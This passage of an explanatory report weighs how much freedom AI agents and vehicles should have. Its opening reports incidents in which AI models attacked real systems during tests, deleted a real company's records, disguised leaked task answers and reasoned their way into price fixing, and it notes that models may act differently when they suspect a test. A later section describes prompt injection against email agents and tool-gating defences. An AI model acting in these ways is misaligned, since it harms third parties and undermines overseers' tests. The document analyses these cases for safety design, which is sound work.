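| July 2026 test | Differed between models | Open internet for every model |
| 100 simulated tasks | Differed between models, along with their training | Same simulated access for every model |
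| Replays of the July attack | Not varied for any one model | Not varied, but information and permission were |

Pan and colleagues count finer controls and better information as capability, but under the definition used here they are affordances. Of the studies covered here, only theirs changed what an agent could reach while keeping the rest of the design the same. Nobody repeated the July test with the same model and less access, so it does not show how much each extra tool adds to the risk. In the comparisons between language models, a higher or lower rate of attacks may come from either ability or training, because developers change both from one model to the next.

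Another of Anthropic's incidents comes closer to separating them. An internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5 spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into other people's systems. It stopped when it later realised its mistake. Mythos 5, in its own incident, continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The contrast suggests that similarly capable models can behave differently, but it may be partly due to chance, because the research model continued its attack most of the time when Anthropic replayed its run.

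### Would a more capable agent know better?

There is a good case that greater capability should make agents safer, because much of the harm they do comes from clumsy mistakes. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because the names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A model with better judgement might have asked whether it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

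Some of the developers' evidence also supports this case. In a similar incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. When Anthropic simulated that incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also generally become rarer across the company's released models. When Anthropic added more *alignment* exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning fell on a test that was not part of that training. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

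System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, contain evidence on both sides. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early version that accidentally found the answers to a task. It submitted the leaked value but widened its stated margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. Anthropic did not see this in the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. In its system cards, Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

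The price-fixing case and the replays of the July attack show a gap in the argument for capable agents. Knowing what people would object to prevents harm only if the agent acts on that knowledge. Mythos 5 could often say correctly that an attack would hurt someone, and attacked anyway. Opus 4.7 had misread its situation, so better understanding would probably have helped, but it is less clear that better understanding would have helped Mythos 5.

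Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem with Mythos 5 was. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has since added one, which makes a repeat of the failure easier to foresee, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

The two organisations also interpret the newer models' better behaviour differently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, whereas the institute cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs on the simulated tasks, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

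Their results also depend heavily on the set-up. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in at most 1 per cent of the institute's runs but took severely harmful action in about 30 per cent of Anthropic's. The two tests used different tasks and counted somewhat different actions. In Anthropic's version, the newer models took harmful action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

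A model's ability to recognise a test makes its results harder to interpret, even if it is not trying to mislead anyone. Suppose a model attacks 20 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent of runs, researchers will record attacks in only 1 per cent of them. A model that attacks 1 per cent of the time everywhere would produce the same figure, but the first model would attack 20 times as often when it did not suspect a test.

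## What happened when vehicles were given more freedom to act, or less?

Vehicle accidents can be easier to analyse than differences between AI models. Engineers often set a vehicle's freedom to act as a number, such as the hardest braking its software may use, and investigators can work out what would have happened with a different number. The four decisions described below all had sensible motives but went wrong. Uber and Waymo restricted what a car could do without a person, while Boeing and Cruise let a machine do more.

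### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

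The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and it never classified her as one. It kept switching her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph.

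The car had plenty of braking force in reserve. Police calculated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road. But Uber had restricted the software in four ways:

- It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 *g*.
- Its braking could grow by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum.
- If a hazard called for harder or more sudden braking than this, the software held off for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over.
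- If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The last rule meant that the software braked least in the worst emergencies. It braked as hard as Uber allowed when that was just enough to avoid a crash, but hardly at all when that was not quite enough.

In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit a woman at 39 mph. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the alert, and her phone was streaming a television show.

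### What harder braking could have done

An idealised calculation shows how much each restriction mattered. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at a speed *v* of 19.3 metres per second when the software identified the emergency. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car stops in *v*²/2*a*, which is 20.7 metres at 0.92 *g*, so the car would have stopped just over a metre before the point of impact.

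At 0.71 *g* the car would have needed 26.6 metres to stop. Its speed after *d* metres is √(*v*² − 2*ad*), so after 22 metres it would still have been doing 18 mph. With the limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would have lost only 2.5*t*² metres per second of speed in the first *t* seconds. It would have covered the 22 metres in 1.22 seconds, before reaching full permitted braking, and hit at 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The table also includes this higher limit.

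| Braking, starting 22 metres away | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.92 *g* at once | Stops in time |
| 0.71 *g* at once | 18 mph |
| 0.71 *g*, with the later build-up limit | 24 mph |
| 0.71 *g*, with the original build-up limit | 35 mph |
| One-second wait, then 0.92 *g* at once | 36 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

An impact at 18 mph has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph, and an impact at 35 mph has about four-fifths. The limit on sudden braking therefore did more harm than the limit on hard braking, and the one-second wait alone made the car's full braking force nearly useless.

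Real brakes take time to respond. A delay of more than 0.07 seconds would have used up the spare metre, and a delay of 0.3 seconds would have led to an impact at about 20 mph, even with braking at 0.92 *g*. Full braking might therefore not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much less violent and given the woman a little longer to walk clear.

That extra time mattered in Volvo's simulations of its emergency braking system, which came with the car but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track, where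 a real car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### False alarms as a reason to hold back

Uber told investigators that it suppressed emergency braking because of false alarms. A car that brakes violently for a nonexistent hazard can cause a crash. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking, but needless emergency stops would probably have caused more rear-end crashes.

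False alarms can outnumber real emergencies because real ones are rare. Suppose a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles, and its software detects that emergency but also reports a false one every 1,000 miles. Then only one alarm in 101 is real. Braking at every alarm is worthwhile only if failing to brake in a real emergency does more than 100 times as much harm as braking for nothing. A death surely outweighs 100 sudden stops on an empty road, but the comparison is less obvious in heavy traffic.

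Waiting a second can greatly improve these odds. If 99 of the 100 false alarms disappear within that second, half of the remaining alarms are real. How dangerous the wait is depends on when it begins. Five seconds before impact, a car usually has time to wait. In Tempe, the car travelled nearly 19 of its last 22 metres while it waited. The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, but objects to combining it with not braking when a crash is unavoidable.

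Uber expected the operator to handle emergencies that its software did not. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blames Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and the software gave no warning when it began to suppress braking. The operator had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it is hard for anyone to stay alert during such uneventful work.

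Volvo's system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the car's brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so both could run together. Uber also dropped the suppression, let the software brake to soften an impact, and put a second person back in the car.

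Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but it had also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car can stop in about 16 metres even with the original limits on braking, so the lower speed alone restored much of the reserve. Tests at the lower speed also do not show how often the new software would brake needlessly at 45 mph.

Better recognition would have helped most, because a machine that detects a problem early needs less spare power to deal with it. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. A car travelling at 45 mph can stop within 80 metres by braking at about a quarter of a *g*, which is firm but ordinary.

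### Boeing's automatic trim

Boeing gave the 737 MAX more freedom to act partly to make it more predictable. A function called MCAS could tilt the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, Boeing added it so that the controls would feel in extreme manoeuvres as they did on earlier 737s. Shepardson and Freed (2019) report in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* that regulators later linked the function to two crashes that killed 346 people.

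MCAS could originally move the tail by about 0.6 degrees in ten seconds. According to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, citing the *New York Times*, the aircraft then handled "less predictably" in flight tests than Boeing wanted just before a stall. Boeing let MCAS operate in more conditions, including lower speeds, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A higher limit at low speed can be reasonable, because at half the speed the tail has to move about four times as far to produce the same force.

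Boeing gave MCAS more control authority while requiring less evidence before it acted. As first planned, it relied on several sensors, including accelerometers and the vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. In the version airlines received, a false reading from one vane was enough to activate MCAS.

Boeing's safety analysis did not reflect the change. The company had rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The SCSC Newsletter (2021), published by a British club for safety engineers, attributes this rating to the assumptions that MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at high speed and that pilots would quickly recognise the fault. The Indonesian report on the first crash, as quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2019), found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified.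 AVweb reports that the change did not trigger another assessment because it did not affect what Boeing considered the most critical phase of flight.

This reasoning leaves out repeated movements, although it is true that a small tail movement at high speed can be more dangerous than a large one at low speed. If the vane kept giving a false reading after the pilots had corrected the tail, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. Two uncorrected commands could move the tail by 5 degrees under the new limit, compared with 1.2 under the old one. The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of authority as three separate safety issues.

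Boeing relied on the pilots to handle a failure, much as Uber relied on its operator. AirlineRatings reports that the company assumed pilots would respond within three seconds and did not examine repeated false activations in its simulator tests. The pilots on the first flight that crashed took longer. *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* summarises a finding that Boeing had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. A bad vane reading can also set off other warnings, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong from several conflicting clues.

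*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), a report by an international panel of regulators, identified a further gap in how the FAA had approved the aircraft. The process concentrated on changed parts and whatever those changes affected. The angle-of-attack vanes were the same as on the previous model, so the process missed them, even though MCAS had given their errors a new and dangerous effect. Ariane 5's alignment function had escaped scrutiny in a similar way. The panel also found that no one had specifically tested how pilots would cope with MCAS.

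Boeing kept MCAS but changed the conditions for activating it. According to the FAA's conclusions, as reproduced by the Senate Commerce Committee, the new version compares both vanes and includes safeguards against false readings. MCAS can still help near a stall, but one broken sensor should no longer be able to activate it.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash using a law firm's report and a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both commissioned by Cruise. The taxi struck the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

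Cruise had given the car the ability to pull over after a collision because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already clashed with the company over congestion and interference with emergency crews. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

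In this case, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The manoeuvre was therefore dangerous and had little purpose. Koopman notes that a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout and that a front wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement. The software did not recognise that a person was trapped, but it responded to the wheel slip by slowing to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

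Staff in Arizona could watch the car's cameras but had no chance to intervene, because the car was already pulling over when they connected, within about five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that it should not have moved again without their approval. Requiring approval would probably have helped, since staff recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing bumps, although Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

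A pause would have done far less harm here than it did in Tempe. Uber's car was moving towards a person while its software waited, covering nearly two metres every tenth of a second. Cruise's car had already stopped, so another ten seconds in the lane would mainly have delayed traffic. Whether a machine should wait for confirmation depends heavily on what happens while it waits.

The taxi also had braking force that it did not use in time. Koopman reports that, according to Exponent's analysis, the car could have avoided the woman completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Cruise, however, says that the car "unavoidably" struck her. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. Slow recognition delayed the braking here, much as a rule had in Tempe.

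Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that, in the same situation, the car would stay where it was. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, testers would have to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such collision. Ordinary road testing is a poor way to find a fault that rare, so engineers have to look for it deliberately, for example by simulating people in unusual positions around the car.

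### Waymo in the dark

Asking a person first can cause delays when many cars ask at once, as happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over and park.

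The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it says they worked well in smaller power cuts. Their weakness was that many cars could need help at once, which could bring the fleet to a halt even if each car's request was sensible. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute. If the cars send ten requests a minute, nobody waits long. If they send 40, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and a car that joins it after half an hour has to wait 30 minutes.

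The power cut may also have been a common-cause failure, because it made the cars need more help and threatened their connection to the people who could give it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed. Axios warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could get in the way in an earthquake, flood or fire.

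Waymo responded by giving its cars more freedom. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was sending its whole fleet an update with more information about regional power cuts, which Waymo expects will help the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The update should shorten the queue of requests to staff, but its safety depends on how often staff used to reject a crossing. If they rejected one in 100, removing the check from 1,000 crossings would let through about ten that a person would have stopped. If they rejected one in 100,000, the checks did little except cause delays. Waymo's account gives neither the rejection rate nor the number of requests.

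### What has to cover the emergency

In each case, the company relied on something else to handle the situations that its decision left uncovered.

| Vehicle | Decision | Reason | What was supposed to cover an emergency | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Limit and delay braking | False alarms | The operator | She was looking away, and the alert came too late |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Raise the authority of MCAS | More predictable handling | The pilots | They faced repeated commands and several alerts |
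| Cruise's taxi | Let the car pull over after a collision | Avoid a second crash and blocked traffic | The software's choice of when to stay put | It misjudged the collision |
| Waymo's taxis | Ask staff to confirm some crossings | Caution in early service | Remote staff | Too many cars asked at once |

Uber's and Waymo's restrictions made the cars more predictable in ordinary conditions. Uber's car was less likely to stop suddenly for no reason, and Waymo's cars did not cross certain junctions without approval. But the outcome in an emergency then depended on a person, and neither company had made sure that person could act in time.

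The earlier example of false alarms shows that the effect of restricting the software depends on how reliable the operator is. In 100,000 miles, the car has 100 false alarms and one real emergency. Suppose that braking for a false alarm does one unit of harm and failing to brake in the real emergency does 1,000. If the software brakes at every alarm, it does 100 units of harm. If it leaves all emergency braking to an operator who ignores the false alarms and catches 95 per cent of real emergencies, the expected harm falls by half, to 50. If the operator misses a third of real emergencies, the expected harm rises to about 333, more than triple the harm when the software brakes.

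A company therefore needs to measure how well the cover works before it removes a reserve. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator and could have checked how often she looked down. Waymo could have simulated a citywide power cut and counted the requests. An automated system can also provide the cover. Volvo's braking system, for example, could have served as a runtime monitor, braking when Uber's software and the operator had both failed to act.

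A vehicle with more freedom to act needs a similar check on the information that triggers its actions. A second sensor became more important once MCAS could move the tail four times as far, and Cruise's car needed better evidence that nobody was underneath before it drove off. To fix their different problems, Uber and Waymo gave their software more freedom, Cruise gave its software less, and Boeing kept MCAS but made it harder to trigger by mistake.

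Four failures cannot show how often such decisions turn out well. When a restriction prevents a needless emergency stop, there is no accident to investigate, and Waymo's checks had apparently caused little trouble before December 2025. Uber's suppression may also have prevented some rear-end collisions, but a fair judgement would require knowing how many false alarms it filtered out, and the NTSB's report does not give that number.

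## How can designers keep the reserve and limit what it may do?

Boeing, Uber, Cruise and Waymo changed what their machines could do after something had gone wrong. Designers can also set limits in advance on the functions a machine contains, the force it uses, the states it enters, the tools it can reach or its general ability. Removing a function also removes that part of the reserve, but a well-placed limit keeps it available for situations that need it.

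### Taking functions out

Removing a function prevents it from starting by mistake and halves the number of on-off combinations that testers have to consider. The Ariane inquiry recommended this approach for any software function that a flight does not need.

Some AI developers have also removed functions to make their systems more predictable. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies. The development lead at a small healthcare software company said that it had cut some functions "in order to make it more predictable". The system then produced fewer unexplained results, and the team had so far explained all the faulty ones. Another company kept its system to confined spaces, and a vehicle maker prepared for mistakes with backup systems, which add capacity instead of removing it. Developers saw removal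 as a practical remedy, but nobody measured the systems before and after.

Removing a function also gives up whatever it might have done in an emergency. Removal is particularly difficult in a neural network, which has no separate block of code for each ability. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train a finished model to "unlearn" it. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends work on both methods for models that anyone can download and modify (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Unlearning needs further tests to confirm that users can't easily train the ability back in. Both methods can also remove useful knowledge. For example, a model that knows little about dangerous viruses is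 less help to a doctor facing an outbreak.

### Limiting force and speed near people

Physical limits leave a function in place but cap how hard the machine can push or how fast it can move. The current (2025) edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers robots that share a workspace with people. Designers of such robots can limit the force of any contact, or make the robot slow down or stop when somebody comes close.

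Slowing down is very effective because the energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed. If the moving parts have an effective mass of 10 kilograms, they carry 5 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. However, each movement then takes four times as long. A cap on force also limits what the arm can do. An arm limited to 100 newtons can hold up about 10 kilograms, so it can't lift a heavier part or pull hard on a jammed one.

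A permanent cap applies even when nobody is near and in emergencies, as Uber's braking limits did. A limit that depends on distance keeps more of the reserve. For example, a robot might take 0.1 seconds to react to a person and then slow at 5 metres per second squared, while the person keeps walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, it covers 0.6 metres before it stops and the person covers 0.8, so it must react when they are at least 1.4 metres apart. At half a metre per second, 0.4 metres is enough. The robot can work at full speed while everyone is far away and slow down as they approach.

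*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this idea in a simulated warehouse. Software checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against limits taken from standards for collaborative robots. This method depends on a sensor that detects people reliably, whereas a weak motor limits how hard a robot can push regardless of its sensor readings.

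### A simple controller behind a complex one

A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex one and overrides it when it reaches set limits. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped develop in the 1990s.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with programs that sort a list. Engineers have a fast program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then runs through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always right however badly the fast program behaves.

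This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. A moving machine is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is the correct one. Simplex therefore tests only whether the simple controller could still rescue the machine afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would put the machine in.
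3. If that state is *recoverable*, meaning that the simple controller can keep the machine safe from there on, the machine carries out the command, even if the command looks odd.
4. If the state is not recoverable, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the machine has settled, the monitor may give control back to the complex controller.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for the aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can stabilise. The complex component can also be a person. After major surgery, a patient may press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to stay safe even if the patient presses it too often.

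Engineers who use Simplex only have to know the set of states the machine cannot leave, which is a much smaller problem than predicting what the complex controller will do. This makes the outcome more predictable, although the machine's actions within those states may be as surprising as before.

### Why the switch has to come early

The unstable machine described earlier shows what this protection costs. Its deviation *x* grows by itself at a rate of 2*x* per second, and its actuators can push back at up to 10 units per second, so it can recover only while *x* is below 5. Suppose the monitor looks only at the deviation, and a delay of *T* seconds passes before the simple controller takes effect. In the worst case, the complex controller spends the whole delay pushing at full strength in the wrong direction. The deviation then reaches (*x* + 5)*e*^(2*T*) − 5. To keep this below 5, the monitor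 has to switch before *x* reaches

10*e*^(−2*T*) − 5

| Delay | Latest safe switching point | Share of the recoverable range open to the complex controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 100% |
| 0.05 seconds | 4.0 | 81% |
| 0.1 seconds | 3.2 | 64% |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.7 | 34% |
| 0.35 seconds | None | 0% |

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the complex controller loses about a third of the states in which it may act, even if it would have handled those states well. With a delay of 0.35 seconds, the monitor can never safely let it take control.

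Checking each command reduces the loss. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the simple controller can take over at once. At a deviation of 4, the monitor can accept any command that pushes outwards at less than about 1 unit per second, because the deviation will still be below 5 at the next check. A monitor with a fixed switching point of 3.2 would already have switched to the simple controller.

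Engineers also have to work out which states are recoverable. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, describe this step as key to setting the switching rule. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that overestimating the recoverable region is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the monitor switch too soon and reduces performance. In the example with a delay of 0.1 seconds, engineers who wrongly put the recoverable limit at 6 would set the switching point at 4.0. The deviation could then reach 6, which is too far to recover from, before the simple controller took effect. If they cautiously put the limit at 4, the switching point would fall to 2.4.

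Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by calculating recoverable states in advance for many different operating conditions. While the machine runs, the monitor uses the results that fit its current situation. It can also choose among several simple controllers. They tested the method in simulations and on a real path-following robot whose complex controller had learned by imitation. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults. The monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds to decide and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

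Jäger and colleagues explain the problems with two other designs that avoid a complete handover. A *safety filter* changes each unsafe command as little as possible, but near the edge of the safe region it may turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. A *blending* design mixes the commands of the two controllers, which can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the machine straight into it.

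Simplex can also switch between its two controllers too often, which can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time for the simple controller to stabilise the machine before the complex one can return. This wait further reduces the machine's performance.

### Runtime monitors in aircraft

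Aviation engineers have turned the idea into a standard, F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM first published in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers a way to gain approval for functions that engineers can't certify by the usual methods, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the revision. The designer first lists the conditions under which the complex function should work, such as a range of speeds. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a *recovery function* that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid the complex function from operating under that condition. This rule addresses the weakness in the vehicle cases, where companies relied on something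 to cover an emergency without making sure that it could.

The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance the task requires. The complex function does not have to, so engineers can update it after approval with less recertification. ASTM also allows a person to act as the recovery function. A designer who chooses this option needs evidence that the person will be watching and will have time to act, as the crash in Tempe shows.

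One of the standard's examples is a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. On the F-16 fighter, the human pilot is the complex component, and the software pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the software's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often have to fly low on purpose, and they couldn't do their job if the software pulled up whenever the ground was close.

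The system therefore has to pull up only when necessary, but before it is too late. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If each pull-up had the same independent chance of failing, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The system is a strong example of a late, rarely used override, although terrain is easier to define as a hazard than most things a self-driving car encounters.

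Monitors work less well when the machine has changed. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can alter how a machine moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. For example, a drone can recover from fewer states after losing a rotor. If the monitor still uses the limits for a healthy drone, it may switch to the backup controller too late.

Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, which must always run on time. Tests on real hardware can expose problems that a simulation misses. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, whose monitors detected faults that researchers had introduced. The same experiments showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware.

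### Showing an agent only the tools it needs

A software agent's actions can be harder to reverse than a drone's drift. Once the agent has sent an email or transferred money, no simple controller can undo the action. Designers can prevent such actions by making the email or payment tool unavailable until the agent needs it.

The principle of *least privilege*, which computer scientists credit to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, is that a component should have only the authority its current task requires. It guards against the *confused deputy*, a program that works correctly but has more authority than it needs, which someone can trick it into misusing. An AI agent is especially easy to trick because it takes instructions in ordinary language. If it reads an email containing the words "forward this thread and then delete it", it may treat them as an order, an attack security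 researchers call *prompt injection*.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested software that decides at every step which tools to show an agent. It shows a risky tool only if the agent needs it to reach the goal and a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, if an agent has to answer an email, the software hides the "send" tool until it has confirmed the recipient. If the agent only has to summarise the email, the tool stays hidden. If no trusted step can authorise a tool the agent needs, the software stops and requests help.

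Researchers built a set of 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 240 trials, they hid instructions in the material that the agent read. Their test agent always obeyed these instructions if it could see the tool it needed to carry them out, which made it the worst case for any defence.

| Tools the agent can see | Tasks completed | Average number of risky tools visible | Hidden instructions that succeed |
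|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 100% | 2.7 | 100% |
| Those it could run at that moment | 100% | 1.5 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 100% | 0.2 | 25% |
| Needed and authorised, low risk penalty | 89% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Needed and authorised, higher risk penalty | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |

The *risk penalty* affects which route the software plans. The software scores each route by adding the number of steps to the penalty multiplied by the risk of the tools, then picks the route with the lowest score. A high-risk tool has a risk of 4. Suppose a task has a shortcut of one high-risk step and a safe route of four low-risk steps. With a penalty of 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the software picks the shortcut. It then refuses to show the agent the shortcut's tool, which is unauthorised, and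 the agent is stuck. With a penalty of 1, the shortcut scores 5 and the software picks the safe route.

This problem blocked half of the tasks that required authorisation when the penalty was 0.5, but the agent completed every task when the penalty was 2. Raising the penalty did not weaken safety, because the authorisation rule stopped unauthorised exposure at every penalty tested. In trials with seven commercial and open models, the extra authorisation steps increased the amount of text the models processed by only about 17 per cent.

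For all seven models, 25 per cent of hidden instructions succeeded without the authorisation rule and none succeeded with it. This is weak evidence of how well the models resist such instructions, because Iyer and Babu made the models choose a tool wherever the system allowed it, and the filter often left them few to choose from. The 25 per cent figure also depends on how many tasks with a dangerous shortcut they chose to include. The zero is more general, since an agent can't call a tool that the software has withheld, but it holds only if the software enforces the list completely.

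The protection fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation. When Iyer and Babu allowed the hidden text to mark an action as approved, 25 per cent of the attacks succeeded, the same as without the rule. Designers have to decide what counts as approval. In the benchmark, reading an email can also authorise the agent to delete it, which would be too permissive for many real offices.

The method also does not stop an agent from misusing a tool after it has gained permission. It works best when each tool does one narrow thing. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, a rule that showed or hid the whole internet connection could not have allowed legitimate software downloads without also allowing the attack. A tool that could only fetch files from an approved list would have allowed those downloads without opening the whole connection.

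### Using a less capable system

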